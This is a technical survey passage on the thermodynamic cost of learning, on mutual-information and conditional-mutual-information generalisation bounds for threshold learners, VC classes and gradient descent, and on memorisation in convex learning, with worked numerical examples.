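The left side adds up the information learned over all patterns. The right side adds up, over all weights, the change in the weight's entropy (ΔS) and the heat it releases (ΔQ), in units where k and T are 1 and information is in nats. For one weight and one pattern, the proof has two steps. First, the prediction depends on the label only through the weight, so by the data-processing inequality it contains no more information about the label than the weight does. Second, by the second law, the weight's entropy change plus the heat it releases is at least zero for each label. Averaged over the labels, that entropy change is ΔS minus the information the weight has gained, so the information gained cannot exceed ΔS + ΔQ.

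Goldt and Seifert define the efficiency of learning, η, as the left side divided by the right. In their one-weight example, the learning force rises steadily to a final strength ν over a time τ. With ν = 5, the neuron eventually predicts the label correctly 98.9% of the time, which amounts to 0.914 bits of information. The efficiency is about 5% if the force is switched on at once, 67% if τ is 100 times the weight's natural relaxation time, and 88% if τ is 1,000 times that, although the neuron learns the same amount in each case.

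With many weights and patterns, they study a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when input and label agree. Its efficiency never reaches 1, however slowly the force rises. The bound also covers only memorised labels, because random labels follow no rule that the network could learn. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017) extends the approach to a network that learns a rule from a teacher and must label new inputs.

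### The limit and real training runs

The bounds are easy to compare with the energy that language models use. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The estimated energy for the computation was 5 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹³ joules. Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin gives these minimums, depending on which bits one counts:

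| Bits erased | Number of bits | Minimum heat (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, at 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All the training text, at 20 bits per token | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 bits for every arithmetic operation | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁵ |

The run used more than 10²¹ times the minimum energy needed to write its weights. If every operation had to discard 16 bits, the minimum would be higher, but the run would still have used about 58 million times that amount. Reversible computing could in principle avoid discarding those bits.

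The limit does not explain differences between runs either. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.1 gigawatt-hours for continuing the training of the earlier models, against roughly 5 for the original training. Both runs had the same number of weights, and so the same minimum energy for writing them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 1,423 megawatt-hours for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which is also more than 10²¹ times the minimum for its weights. The amount of computation and the efficiency of the hardware determine these figures.

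Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, estimates the minimum energy needed to run and train a network built from elastic elements instead of digital logic. Making predictions would require no work in the limit of slow operation. Training would still take a few kT per parameter, because the parameters have to change and settle. For a model with 671 billion parameters, that comes to about 10⁻²² joules per training token, compared with about 10⁻¹ joules on current hardware. The estimate leaves out the energy needed for storing the weights, control and error correction.

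### Engines of cognition

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, applied this physics to knowledge. He starts from Liouville's theorem: the laws of motion preserve the volume of a set of possible states. A process can therefore reduce a glass of water from four possible states to one only if something else spreads out over four. But if a memory already matches the water's state, the two together have 2 bits of entropy instead of 4, and a process can use the match to put the water into a single known state while the memory keeps its 2 bits.

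If a mind could come to match the world without interacting with it, it could use Szilard's engine to turn heat into work without doing any work to gain the information, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing can gain mutual information with something else without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. On this view, accurate beliefs require observation, and a mind is a kind of engine that must give off waste heat to the extent that it is inefficient.

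Learning requires interaction, because the data-processing inequality implies that two systems evolving separately cannot become more correlated. The interaction can be indirect, through a third system or through a creature's ancestors, so an inborn expectation may be accurate even if the individual who holds it has never made a relevant observation.

Copying the water's state into a blank memory, however, leaves the total entropy at 2 bits, and on Bennett's account it can be done without work. The work is needed to prepare the blank memory. Yudkowsky treats whether to attribute the work to the observation or to the erasure as a matter of wording, which is fair for a complete cycle but not for a learner that still has blank memory to fill.

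Equating mutual information with accurate belief is an epistemological claim that does not follow from the second law. Someone who always believes that the molecule is on the left is right half the time but has zero bits of information about its position. If they instead always recorded the opposite side, they would never be right, yet the record would hold a full bit and could run the engine with the pulley reversed. Calling a belief accurate also requires an account of what the memory's state means, and denying that a lucky guess is knowledge requires the view that reliability matters.

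The argument doesn't cover mathematical knowledge, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because a reversible computer could work out logical truths while giving off arbitrarily little heat. It also doesn't account for the computing time that makes noisy parity hard to learn.

Earman and Norton's objection to the literature on Maxwell's demon also applies here. If a mind is a physical system that obeys the second law, it cannot violate that law, and showing this requires no principle about information. If it is not such a system, a principle about information will not constrain it either. Bennett concedes much of this, but defends Landauer's principle as a way to teach that acquiring information need not by itself generate heat.

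## A threshold on a line: generalisation bounds from mutual information

Suppose numbers on a line have labels that change from 0 to 1 at an unknown cut-off. A learner sees a sample S of n labelled numbers and estimates the cut-off, so its state W is a single position on the line. Some theorems bound the gap between a learner's loss on new data and its loss on the sample in terms of the mutual information I(W;S). The main theorem of this kind can give no guarantee at all for cut-off learners, even though they are among the best behaved in learning theory and a single position should hold little information about the sample.

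### From information to the gap

The gap arises because the learner chooses its hypothesis and scores it on the same sample. If it scored the hypothesis on a fresh sample of the same size, the average score would equal the expected loss on new data. The gap is therefore the difference between two averages of the same score, one pairing each hypothesis with the sample that produced it and the other pairing it with an unrelated sample. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the two resulting distributions of pairs, so it limits how far apart the averages can be.

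The proof uses a standard inequality, which holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function g:

D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g].

Let P be the matched pairs and Q the unrelated ones, and let g be λ times the amount by which the loss on the paired sample falls short of the expected loss on new data. Under P, the average of g is λ times the gap. Under Q the average is zero, and the last term is at most λ²σ²/(2n), where σ measures how widely a fixed hypothesis's loss varies from one example to the next. So

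I(W;S) ≥ λ · gap − λ²σ²/(2n).

The right side is largest when λ = n · gap/σ². Substituting this value and rearranging gives

gap ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S)/n),

with information in nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ can be ½.

Russo and Zou proved a version of this bound in 2016 for a finite set of hypotheses, using the mutual information between W and the losses of all the hypotheses on the sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to infinite sets and replaced that quantity with I(W;S), which is never smaller but is usually easier to calculate.

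Suppose the learner chooses among 1,024 hypotheses using 1,000 examples. Its state has at most 10 bits of entropy, or 6.93 nats, so the gap is at most √(6.93/2,000) ≈ 0.059. The actual gap can come close to this bound. If the labels are coin tosses and each hypothesis guesses at random, every hypothesis has a true error rate of 0.5, and its error rate on 1,000 examples typically differs from that by 0.016. A learner that picks the best of the 1,024 will have an error rate of about 0.449 on the sample and 0.5 on new data, a gap of about 0.051.

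Ten bits is an upper limit, and the learner may hold far less about the sample. For example, in noiseless parity with 100 input bits and 120 random examples, a learner that fits the sample recovers the true rule in all but about one sample in a million, so its state hardly depends on which examples it saw. I(W;S) is at most about 0.0001 bits, by a calculation in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020). The same learner holds nearly 100 bits about the source if all the parity rules were equally likely beforehand.

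Xu and Raginsky also use the bound to design learners. They add a penalty proportional to I(W;S) to the loss on the sample. Minimising a relaxed form of this objective gives the Gibbs algorithm, which picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the loss on the sample rises. Among the 1,024 random guessers, a heavy penalty makes the choice nearly independent of the data and the generalisation gap nearly zero. The error rate on new data stays at 0.5 with or without the penalty, because every hypothesis guesses at random.

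The bound concerns an average over samples, and it allows rare disasters. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove that the chance of a gap larger than ε is less than

(I(W;S) + 1)/(2nε² − 1),

with information in bits. For 10 bits, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1, that is about 5.5%. For a hypothesis chosen without looking at the data, the chance would be too small to matter. The difference is not an artefact of the proof. Bassily and colleagues construct a learner that holds a bounded number of bits for any n and always fits its sample, but in at least one sample in n it returns a hypothesis that is wrong on at least half of all new inputs.

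### One example at a time

I(W;S) can exceed what matters for the gap, because the gap is an average over single examples. A learner that sees two coin flips and keeps only whether they match holds 1 bit about the pair but nothing about either flip. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, apply the same argument to each example Zᵢ separately and average the results:

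gap ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W;Zᵢ)).

This bound is never worse than the one for the whole sample. By the chain rule, I(W;S) is the sum of the information W carries about each example given the ones before it. Because the examples are independent, conditioning on the earlier ones cannot reduce the information W carries about the next, so the terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S). The square root is concave, so the average of the roots is at most the root of the average.

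The per-example bound can be finite even when the bound based on I(W;S) is infinite. Suppose the learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by averaging 100 draws, and the loss is squared error. I(W;S) is infinite because the average is an exact function of the sample and varies continuously. But each draw shares only 0.007 bits with the average, and a form of the per-example bound suited to squared error comes to about 0.14. The true gap is 0.02, so this bound is about seven times too large.

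### An easy problem with unlimited information

A cut-off learner is proper if its output is itself a cut-off, and consistent if that cut-off labels every training example correctly. Any learner that is both can mislabel a new number only if the number falls between the largest training number labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The new number is then the closest to the true cut-off on its own side among n + 1 numbers drawn in the same way, the n training numbers and itself. The chance of this is at most 2/(n+1). With 1,000 examples, the average error rate is therefore at most 0.2%, whatever the distribution of the numbers and however finely the line is divided.

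The most obvious learner of this kind returns the smallest training number labelled 1. On a continuous line, that number has infinitely many digits, and the learner reveals all of them, so I(W;S) is infinite. Suppose instead that the line has N positions, the numbers are spread evenly over them and the true cut-off is in the middle. The table below gives I(W;S) and the resulting bound on the gap for 1,000 examples. Its last two columns are for a learner that picks at random among all the cut-offs that fit the sample. Bassily and colleagues show that I(W;S) for this second learner is at most about log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits.

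| Positions on the line | Smallest positive example: bits | Bound on gap | Random fitting cut-off: bits, at most | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2³² | 23.5 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 55.5 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,015 | 0.59 | 11 | 0.06 |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 4,087 | 1.19 | 13 | 0.07 |

The actual gap is 0.001 or less in every row. A bound above 1 gives no information, because the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1.

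Choosing at random keeps the information small, but the information still grows with N. Bassily and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable for any proper consistent learner. Suppose the line has 2ᵏ positions and the learner is deterministic. Each sample has one example at position i with label 0, one at a higher position j with label 1, and all the rest at position 1 with label 0. A table holds the learner's cut-off for each such sample in row i, column j and in row j, column i, and holds i in row i, column i. Every entry then lies between its row number and its column number.

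Some row of this table must contain at least k + 1 different values. This is easy to check for two positions. For a larger table, we split the line in half and use induction. The quarter of the table that covers the lower half of the line has a row with k different values, all in the lower half. The quarter that covers the upper half has a column with k different values, all in the upper half. In the full table, this row and column cross in one cell. If the cell's value is in the upper half, it is new to the row, and if it is in the lower half, it is new to the column. So either the row or the column has at least k + 1 different values. If it is the column, the matching row has the same values because the table is symmetric.

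An opponent who knows the learner can now choose a bad source for it. The source mostly produces position 1, sometimes the position of that row, and sometimes a position drawn uniformly from the columns with different values. When the sample contains one row position and one column position, the learner's cut-off reveals which column was drawn, which is about log₂ k bits of information. Since k is log₂ N, the information grows as log log N. The same argument works for randomised learners, with each cell of the table holding a probability distribution.

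The bound that Bassily and colleagues derived from this also shrinks as 1/n², because they required the two informative examples to appear in particular places in the sample. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, removed this factor. They showed that shuffling the sample before learning never increases the information a learner reveals, so they only needed to consider learners that ignore the order. The informative pair may then appear anywhere in the sample, which happens in a fixed share of samples for any n. They also proved that with d separate lines, each with its own cut-off, a proper consistent learner can be forced to reveal on the order of d log log(N/d) bits.

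In practice log log N is tiny. For 64-bit numbers, log₂ log₂ N is 6, and the random learner's 7 bits give a bound of 0.05. The result matters because no learner of this kind has a limit that holds for every size of line, or any finite limit on a continuous line. The result assumes that an opponent chooses the source after seeing the learner. A learner that knows how the numbers are distributed can prepare a short list of well-spaced cut-offs in advance and output one of them, moving to a finer list only when nothing on the current one fits. Bassily and colleagues show that this takes only on the order of log n bits. They leave open whether improper or inconsistent learners could avoid the growth with N.

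None of this makes the cut-off learners bad, because the theorem shows only that little information implies a small gap, not that a lot of information implies a large one. The digits of a training number help an observer identify it, but they give the learner no extra freedom to fit accidental labels, since a cut-off can label n numbers in only n + 1 ways. The per-example bound does not help either. On a continuous line, the smallest positive example is exactly the i-th training number about once in n samples, while an unrelated number would never match it exactly, and this makes I(W;Zᵢ) infinite.

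### One bit per example

Steinke and Zakynthinou's repair limits each example to one bit. Imagine that the source produces n pairs of examples instead of n single ones. A fair coin toss for each pair decides which of the two the learner trains on. The unused examples are called ghosts, and they exist only in the analysis. Now show an observer all 2n examples, called the supersample, and then the learner's state W. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is what W reveals about the coin tosses U:

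CMI = I(W; U | pairs).

CMI is at most n bits because there are only n tosses. A learner that stores its whole sample reaches this maximum if no pair contains two identical examples. According to *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021), if the source never produces the same example twice, the result is the same whether the observer tries to identify the tosses or the sample.

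Here is a small case with three pairs and a true cut-off of 0.5:

| Pair | One example | The other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.66 |

The learner returns the smallest training number labelled 1. This is 0.52 if the toss for pair B selects it, which has probability ½. Otherwise it is 0.66 if the toss for pair C selects it, which has probability ¼ overall. If neither is selected, the answer is 0.74 or 0.90, with probability ⅛ each. The entropy of the answer is 1.75 bits, so the state reveals 1.75 of the 3 bits in the tosses. With more pairs the probabilities keep halving, and the entropy stays below 2 bits for any number of examples and any size of line.

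The chain rule shows where the rest of the information went:

I(W;S) = I(W; pairs) + CMI.

For 64-bit numbers and 1,000 examples, fewer than 2 of the learner's 55.5 bits are about the tosses, and more than 53 are about which 2,000 numbers the source produced. On a continuous line, the information about the numbers is infinite, but the CMI is still below 2 bits.

CMI is enough to bound the gap. With the pairs fixed, the gap is the average difference in loss between the ghost and the training example in each pair. If the tosses were unrelated to W, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and the average would be zero. The earlier inequality then gives

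gap ≤ √(2 CMI/n),

with CMI in nats and a loss between 0 and 1. A difference between two losses ranges from −1 to 1, so σ is 1 instead of ½, and the bound is twice as large for the same number of bits. For the 1,024 hypotheses it gives 0.118 in place of 0.059, so the older bound is still the better one when the list is short.

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a much tighter bound for learners that always fit their sample. Such a learner's expected loss on new data is at most CMI/n, with CMI in bits. The cut-off learner therefore has an expected error rate of at most 2/1,000 = 0.002, and the true value is about 0.001.

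### VC dimension

The same approach covers any set of rules with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have dimension 1, because no cut-off can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Rules that label an interval 1 and everything else 0 have dimension 2. A result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of ways that such rules can label m inputs to at most

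C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d).

For cut-offs and 2,000 inputs this is 2,001, out of 2²⁰⁰⁰ conceivable labellings.

Steinke and Zakynthinou show that for any set of rules with VC dimension d, some learner that fits its sample as well as the rules allow has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2 nats. The learner lists the rules in a fixed order and, when several fit the sample equally well, returns the earliest. For any fixed pairs, whatever the coin tosses were, its output is the earliest of all the rules that label the 2n inputs in the same way, since an earlier one would have fitted the sample equally well and been returned instead. The learner therefore has at most one possible output for each labelling the rules can produce. There are at most e²nᵈ such labellings, and the CMI is at most the logarithm of that number, d ln n + 2.

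With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 103 bits out of a possible 1,000. If one of the rules is exactly right, the expected error rate is at most about 0.1.

Many cut-offs fit any given sample, and without the fixed order a learner could choose one whose later digits encode the entire sample. It would predict as well as any other consistent learner, but its CMI would be close to n bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou also define a weaker measure, evaluated CMI, to compare CMI with uniform stability, an older condition under which replacing one training example barely changes the loss on any input. For evaluated CMI, the observer sees only the losses on the 2n examples, not the state, so the hidden digits make no difference. A cut-off can label 2,000 numbers in only 2,001 ways, so this learner's evaluated CMI is at most 11 bits. However, a guarantee based on evaluated CMI covers only the loss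 that the observer saw, while CMI gives guarantees for every loss at once.

### Five learners and a vote

When one of the rules is exactly right, the best possible expected error rate for rules of VC dimension d is of order d/n. Researchers established this in 1994 by analysing a learner directly, without information theory. The CMI limit gives (d log n)/n instead. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that a better learner would remove the factor log n, and proved it for cut-offs, where the limit of 2 bits does not depend on n.

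*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) removes the factor for evaluated CMI. Its learner shuffles the sample and divides it into five equal parts. It repeats some examples within each part, so that each part looks like a series of independent draws from the whole sample. It then trains a good base learner on each part and labels new inputs by majority vote.

The proof adds up the entropy of whether the vote is wrong on each of the 2n examples. Let p be the probability, over the coin tosses, that a base learner is wrong about a given example. When p is small, the vote is rarely wrong and the entropy is small, but many examples may have small p. The base learner's average error rate limits how many, and this limit doubles each time p halves. If the vote were wrong with probability about p, these two effects would cancel, and every scale of p would add to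 the total, bringing back a factor like log n. If the vote is wrong with probability about p², the contributions shrink quickly as p falls, and the total stays of order d.

Five voters make this possible. An opponent may choose the supersample, so the voter trained on the part that contains an example, or its ghost, may always be wrong about that example. With three voters, one more mistake would then make the majority wrong, which happens with probability about 2p. With five, two of the other four must also be wrong, and because they trained on separate parts, this has probability at most 6p². For p = 0.01, that is 0.0006 with five voters instead of about 0.02 with three. Hanneke and Wang show that three voters are enough if the supersample is drawn from the source rather than chosen by an opponent.

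The result concerns growth rates, and its constants are very large. Hanneke and Wang's limit on evaluated CMI is 1,920 · n · R(n/5) bits, where R(m) is the base learner's expected error rate on m examples. If R(m) is d/m, the limit is 9,600d bits. This is below the n-bit cap only when there are more than 9,600 examples per unit of VC dimension. The older limit of about d log₂ n bits is smaller for any sample that could exist.

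The conjecture about CMI itself is still open. According to Hanneke and Wang, earlier work showed that proper learners cannot remove the factor log n for every set of rules, so a learner that does would have to be improper. Theirs is, because a majority vote of five rules need not be one of the rules. But an observer who sees the whole classifier may learn more about the coin tosses than one who sees only the losses, and nobody has yet found a learner for which this extra information stays of order d.

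## Gradient descent: good generalisation with high information

CMI gives a useful generalisation bound for the cut-off learner, even though I(W;S) can be infinite. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which returns a long list of real numbers, and CMI can fail to give a useful bound for it. Most proofs of this failure concern stochastic convex optimisation, a family of problems simple enough that theorists know how well gradient descent performs on them.

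### Why gradient descent works on convex problems

In these problems the learner's state W is a vector of d weights, and a weight vector w has loss f(w,z) on an example z. The loss is convex in the weights, so its graph is shaped like a bowl and going downhill always leads towards a lowest point. The goal is to find weights with the lowest possible average loss over the source. To keep the problem learnable, the weights must stay within a distance R of zero, and moving them by a distance r may change the loss by at most Lr.

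If a model has many more weights than examples, some weight vectors fit the sample perfectly and still do badly on new data. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, points out that avoiding all such vectors takes on the order of d examples, where d is the number of weights. Yet on convex problems, some algorithms come within ε of the lowest possible loss after on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large d is. He therefore treats convex problems as a model of large neural networks, where success also depends on which algorithm is used.

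Gradient descent is one of these algorithms if its steps are small enough. It starts at zero, moves the weights a distance proportional to η against the gradient of the average training loss, pulls them back if they have gone beyond R, and repeats this T times. Replacing one of the n examples changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. Two runs that differ in one example therefore drift apart slowly, and convexity prevents later steps from magnifying the difference much. An algorithm this insensitive to single examples cannot have fitted any of them closely. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, quote the resulting limit:

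gap ≤ 4L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n.

With 10,000 examples, L = R = 1 and 100 million steps with η = 0.000001, the generalisation gap is at most 0.08, and the training loss ends within about 0.005 of its minimum. In general the excess loss is of order LR/√n, which is the best any learner can guarantee. None of these bounds depends on the number of weights.

### Counting the information in each step

Information theory has had some success with Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent that adds random noise to the weights at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes it as a way of drawing weights approximately from a Bayesian posterior. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) showed that one can count, step by step, the information such an algorithm gains from the data.

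An observer who sees the weights after every step learns at least as much about the sample as one who sees only the final weights. By the chain rule, the first observer's total is the sum of what each step adds. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) writes a step's contribution as a difference of two entropies, that of the new weights given the old ones, minus the same entropy when the sample is also known. If each step uses the whole sample, only the added noise is left uncertain in the second case. The step is then a noisy channel with the gradient as its signal. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation s, a step adds at most

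(d/2) ln(1 + η²L²/(ds²)) ≤ η²L²/(2s²) nats.

With gradient norms of at most L = 1, step size η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation s = 0.014, each step adds at most 0.25 nats of information, so 1,000 steps add at most 250. For 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is then 0.11.

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) tightened this bound by giving the observer part of the sample in advance, so that only information about the rest counts. If the observer knows all but one example, that example contributes only 1/n of each gradient, and the bound in this example falls from 0.11 to 0.0011. In their experiments, the terms in the new bound were orders of magnitude smaller than those based on gradient size.

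Haghifam and colleagues describe the bounds for Langevin dynamics as non-vacuous for modern architectures and data sets, but this is a low standard, since it means only that the bounds are lower than the worst possible loss. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) illustrate how far a non-vacuous bound can be from the actual error, using a related bound that limits how far a random distribution of weights may move from a reference distribution. They trained a small network with noisy weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. It misclassified 2.8% of the training images and 3.4% of new ones, while the bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.1%. With random labels the bound exceeded 100%, so it did at least distinguish learning from memorising.

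Ordinary gradient descent has no added noise. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) handled this by adding noise only in the analysis, then adding a term to the bound for the difference in loss between the noisy weights and the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) lets the shape of this noise depend on the course of training instead of fixing it beforehand.

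Noise interferes more with training as the number of weights grows. If the network in the example above has a million weights, the noise added at each step has a total length of about 14, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.01. The bound of 0.0011 is correct, but it may apply to an algorithm that has learned nothing. Livni makes the general point that in high dimensions, Langevin noise strong enough to erase the information also leaves a large training loss.

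### Weights that list the training set

Haghifam and colleagues constructed a convex problem in which the weights learned by plain gradient descent show which examples were in the training set. With n training examples, each example is a row of d = 2n² positions with a single 1 in a random position, and the loss is minus the weight at that position. Gradient descent raises the weight at every position where a training example has its 1 and leaves the others at zero. With 100 examples there are 20,000 positions, and about 100 of them end up with a weight of 0.1.

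An observer who has the 100 pairs of candidates can recover the coin tosses by checking which candidate in each pair has a positive weight. In about 37% of draws, all 200 candidates have different positions and the observer recovers every toss. In the other draws, the observer still recovers nearly all of them. CMI is therefore close to its maximum of n bits. For convex problems the CMI bound is LR√(8 CMI/n), with CMI in nats, which is about 2.4 here for any n. The loss lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2 and the bound is vacuous. The actual gap is 0.1 at n = 100 and shrinks as 1/√n.

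Evaluated CMI, which uses only the losses, fails in the same way. The loss is −0.1 on each training example and 0 on nearly every unused one, so the losses identify the training set as surely as the weights do. Treating each example separately doesn't help either, because each pair still reveals about one bit.

Haghifam and colleagues then examined whether imaginary noise on the final weights could hide the sample. In a second construction, each example has d features set by coin tosses, and d is so large that some features are 0 in all the training examples. Gradient descent treats the weights of those features differently, so the final weights reveal which features they are, and this reveals the sample. For 20 examples, the construction would have about 630 million weights, with telltale values of 0.005. Noise of only 0.00004 per weight would raise the loss by about 0.5, because its effect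 adds up over all the weights. Noise weak enough to keep the loss low is therefore far too weak to hide the sample.

### What every accurate learner reveals

These constructions leave open whether another algorithm could match the accuracy of gradient descent with weights that reveal less about the sample. Livni showed that none can when the information is measured by I(W;S). In his problem, the source has d coins of unknown bias, each example records one toss of every coin as ±1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between the weights and the example. The best weights are the scaled biases of the coins, so the task is to estimate d averages.

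His proof uses a fingerprinting lemma from privacy research: any estimate of a coin's bias that is better than a blind guess must, on average, correlate with the tosses it came from. The estimate for each coin therefore reveals a little about the sample, and the total grows with the number of coins. For any algorithm that reaches an error of ε from n examples, some setting of the biases makes I(W;S) at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), ignoring logarithms. With n and ε fixed, this bound grows in proportion to d, although the number of examples needed does not depend on d. A finer analysis shows that the mutual-information bound can at best guarantee an error of order √(d/n). For 10,000 examples and a million coins, √(d/n) is 10, whereas the excess loss of the sample average is of order 1/n.

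A large number of bits does not show how many examples the learner has retained, since a single stored example could account for d of them. CMI allows at most one bit per example, and Livni asked whether an optimal learner could keep CMI well below √n. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) that it cannot. For every learner that reaches an error of ε, some source makes its CMI at least of order 1/ε², which is also the number of examples that the best algorithms need. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, the CMI and the number of examples are both of order 1/ε. For an optimal learner, the CMI bound on the gap is therefore a constant, however much data the learner has.

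Attias and colleagues also adapted the proof to test whether an observer can recognise training examples. The observer knows the source, sees the weights and one example at a time, and must say whether each example was in the training set, while almost never mistaking a fresh example for a training one. With enough dimensions, the observer recognises a constant fraction of the training set with probability at least 1/3.

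A learner that stores only the average of 1,000 examples, each a million fair coin flips scored as ±1, can still recognise those examples. It multiplies the average by a candidate, coordinate by coordinate, and takes the mean of the products. A training example scores about 0.001, because it makes up a thousandth of the average. A fresh example scores zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00003. The two scores are more than 30 standard deviations apart, yet the generalisation gap in mean squared error is only 0.002. The average is a minimal sufficient statistic for the biases of the coins, so the learner could not store less without losing information about the source.

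Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, find the level of accuracy at which this becomes unavoidable. They compare with differentially private learners, whose output distribution hardly changes when one example changes. In the ordinary Euclidean setting, the best private error is of order 1/√n + √d/n at a fixed level of privacy. With 10,000 examples and a million weights, that is about 0.1, against 0.01 without privacy, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner can reach an error of 0.1 without letting an observer recognise any of its examples. Any learner that does better by more than a logarithmic factor, and uses no more data than it needs, must let an observer recognise a constant fraction of them.

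Voitovych and colleagues show that rules with a finite VC dimension d, by contrast, can be learned so that an observer can recognise at most about d log² n of the n training examples, a small part of a large sample. This holds even for cut-offs, which no private algorithm can learn on a continuous line.

### Rare cases and irrelevant details

An average reveals its examples as a side effect, but in other problems the learner has to store individual cases because it will meet them again. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that this happens when the data source has a long tail, with many kinds of example that are each rare but together common.

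Suppose a source has 1,000 rare kinds, each making up 1/10,000 of the data, and the label of each kind is a coin toss fixed in advance. In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these kinds appear exactly once. A learner that guessed their labels instead of memorising them would add 1.8 percentage points to its error rate, because these kinds make up 3.7% of new data. Suppose the source also has a million kinds that together make up 1% of the data, each so rare that the learner will almost certainly never meet it twice. About 100 of them appear in the sample, and the learner can't tell them apart from the 368. Its best policy is to memorise all 468 labels, even though about 100 of them will almost certainly never be useful.

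Feldman's argument concerns labels, but in the clusters of Brown and colleagues, an accurate learner must also keep most of the irrelevant features of its examples. Convex problems do not require this because, as Voitovych and colleagues note, a learner can round its weights and so hold far less information than the training set contains. For example, n = 1,000 examples of d coin tosses contain up to 1,000d bits, but by Livni's rounding argument the learner needs only on the order of d log n. An observer can then recognise a training example without being able to reconstruct it.

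### Compressing the weights

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, replied that the failures come from measuring information in the full weight vector. They multiply the weights by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers, add noise, and expand the result back to the original size. Their bound is the CMI term for the compressed weights plus the change in the gap caused by compression. In the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, the gap depends only on the inner product of the weights with the difference between the averages of the sample and the source. Random projection preserves inner products on average, and reducing the weights to a single number is enough.

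For the linear loss of Attias and colleagues, this gives a gap of at most 8LR/√n, whereas the older bound did not shrink with n. But the new bound holds for every learner and every source in this problem, so it doesn't explain why one algorithm generalises better than another. A standard argument without information theory gives the same rate, as Livni had already noted for his problem. In the example of a million coins, the compressed bound is about 0.5, while the gap itself is 0.002.

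Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove that every learner in this problem has a compressed version with nearly the same gap, and that no observer can reliably recognise a large part of the training set from the compressed version. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. This is consistent with the theorem of Attias and colleagues because that theorem applies to accurate learners whose weights stay within a fixed distance of zero. The compressed weights equal the originals on average but can be much farther from zero, and a small gap is easier to achieve than accuracy.

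### Measuring predictions

Another reply is to measure the information in the learner's predictions. This works well for rules with a finite VC dimension, as the majority vote of Hanneke and Wang shows, because each loss is 0 or 1 and an accurate learner's losses are nearly all 0. In a convex problem the loss is a real number, and a difference in the third decimal place can reveal as much as a difference of 1.

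In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) considers an observer who sees only one number per pair, the loss on one candidate minus the loss on the other. For a class of linear predictors with at least on the order of n weights, Yueksel shows that every learner that is accurate across a family of sources, using the smallest sufficient sample, still reveals on the order of n bits for some source in the family. The result requires accuracy across the family because a learner facing a single known source could output the right weights without looking at the data. Yueksel had the main results checked by computer.

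He also measured the effect for ridge regression, which here amounts to averaging the sample, on synthetic data with 50 to 3,000 examples. The loss differences revealed about 0.9 bits per pair at every sample size. The generalisation gap fell from about 0.017 to 0.0003, but the information bound stayed above 2, or 128 to 6,290 times the gap.

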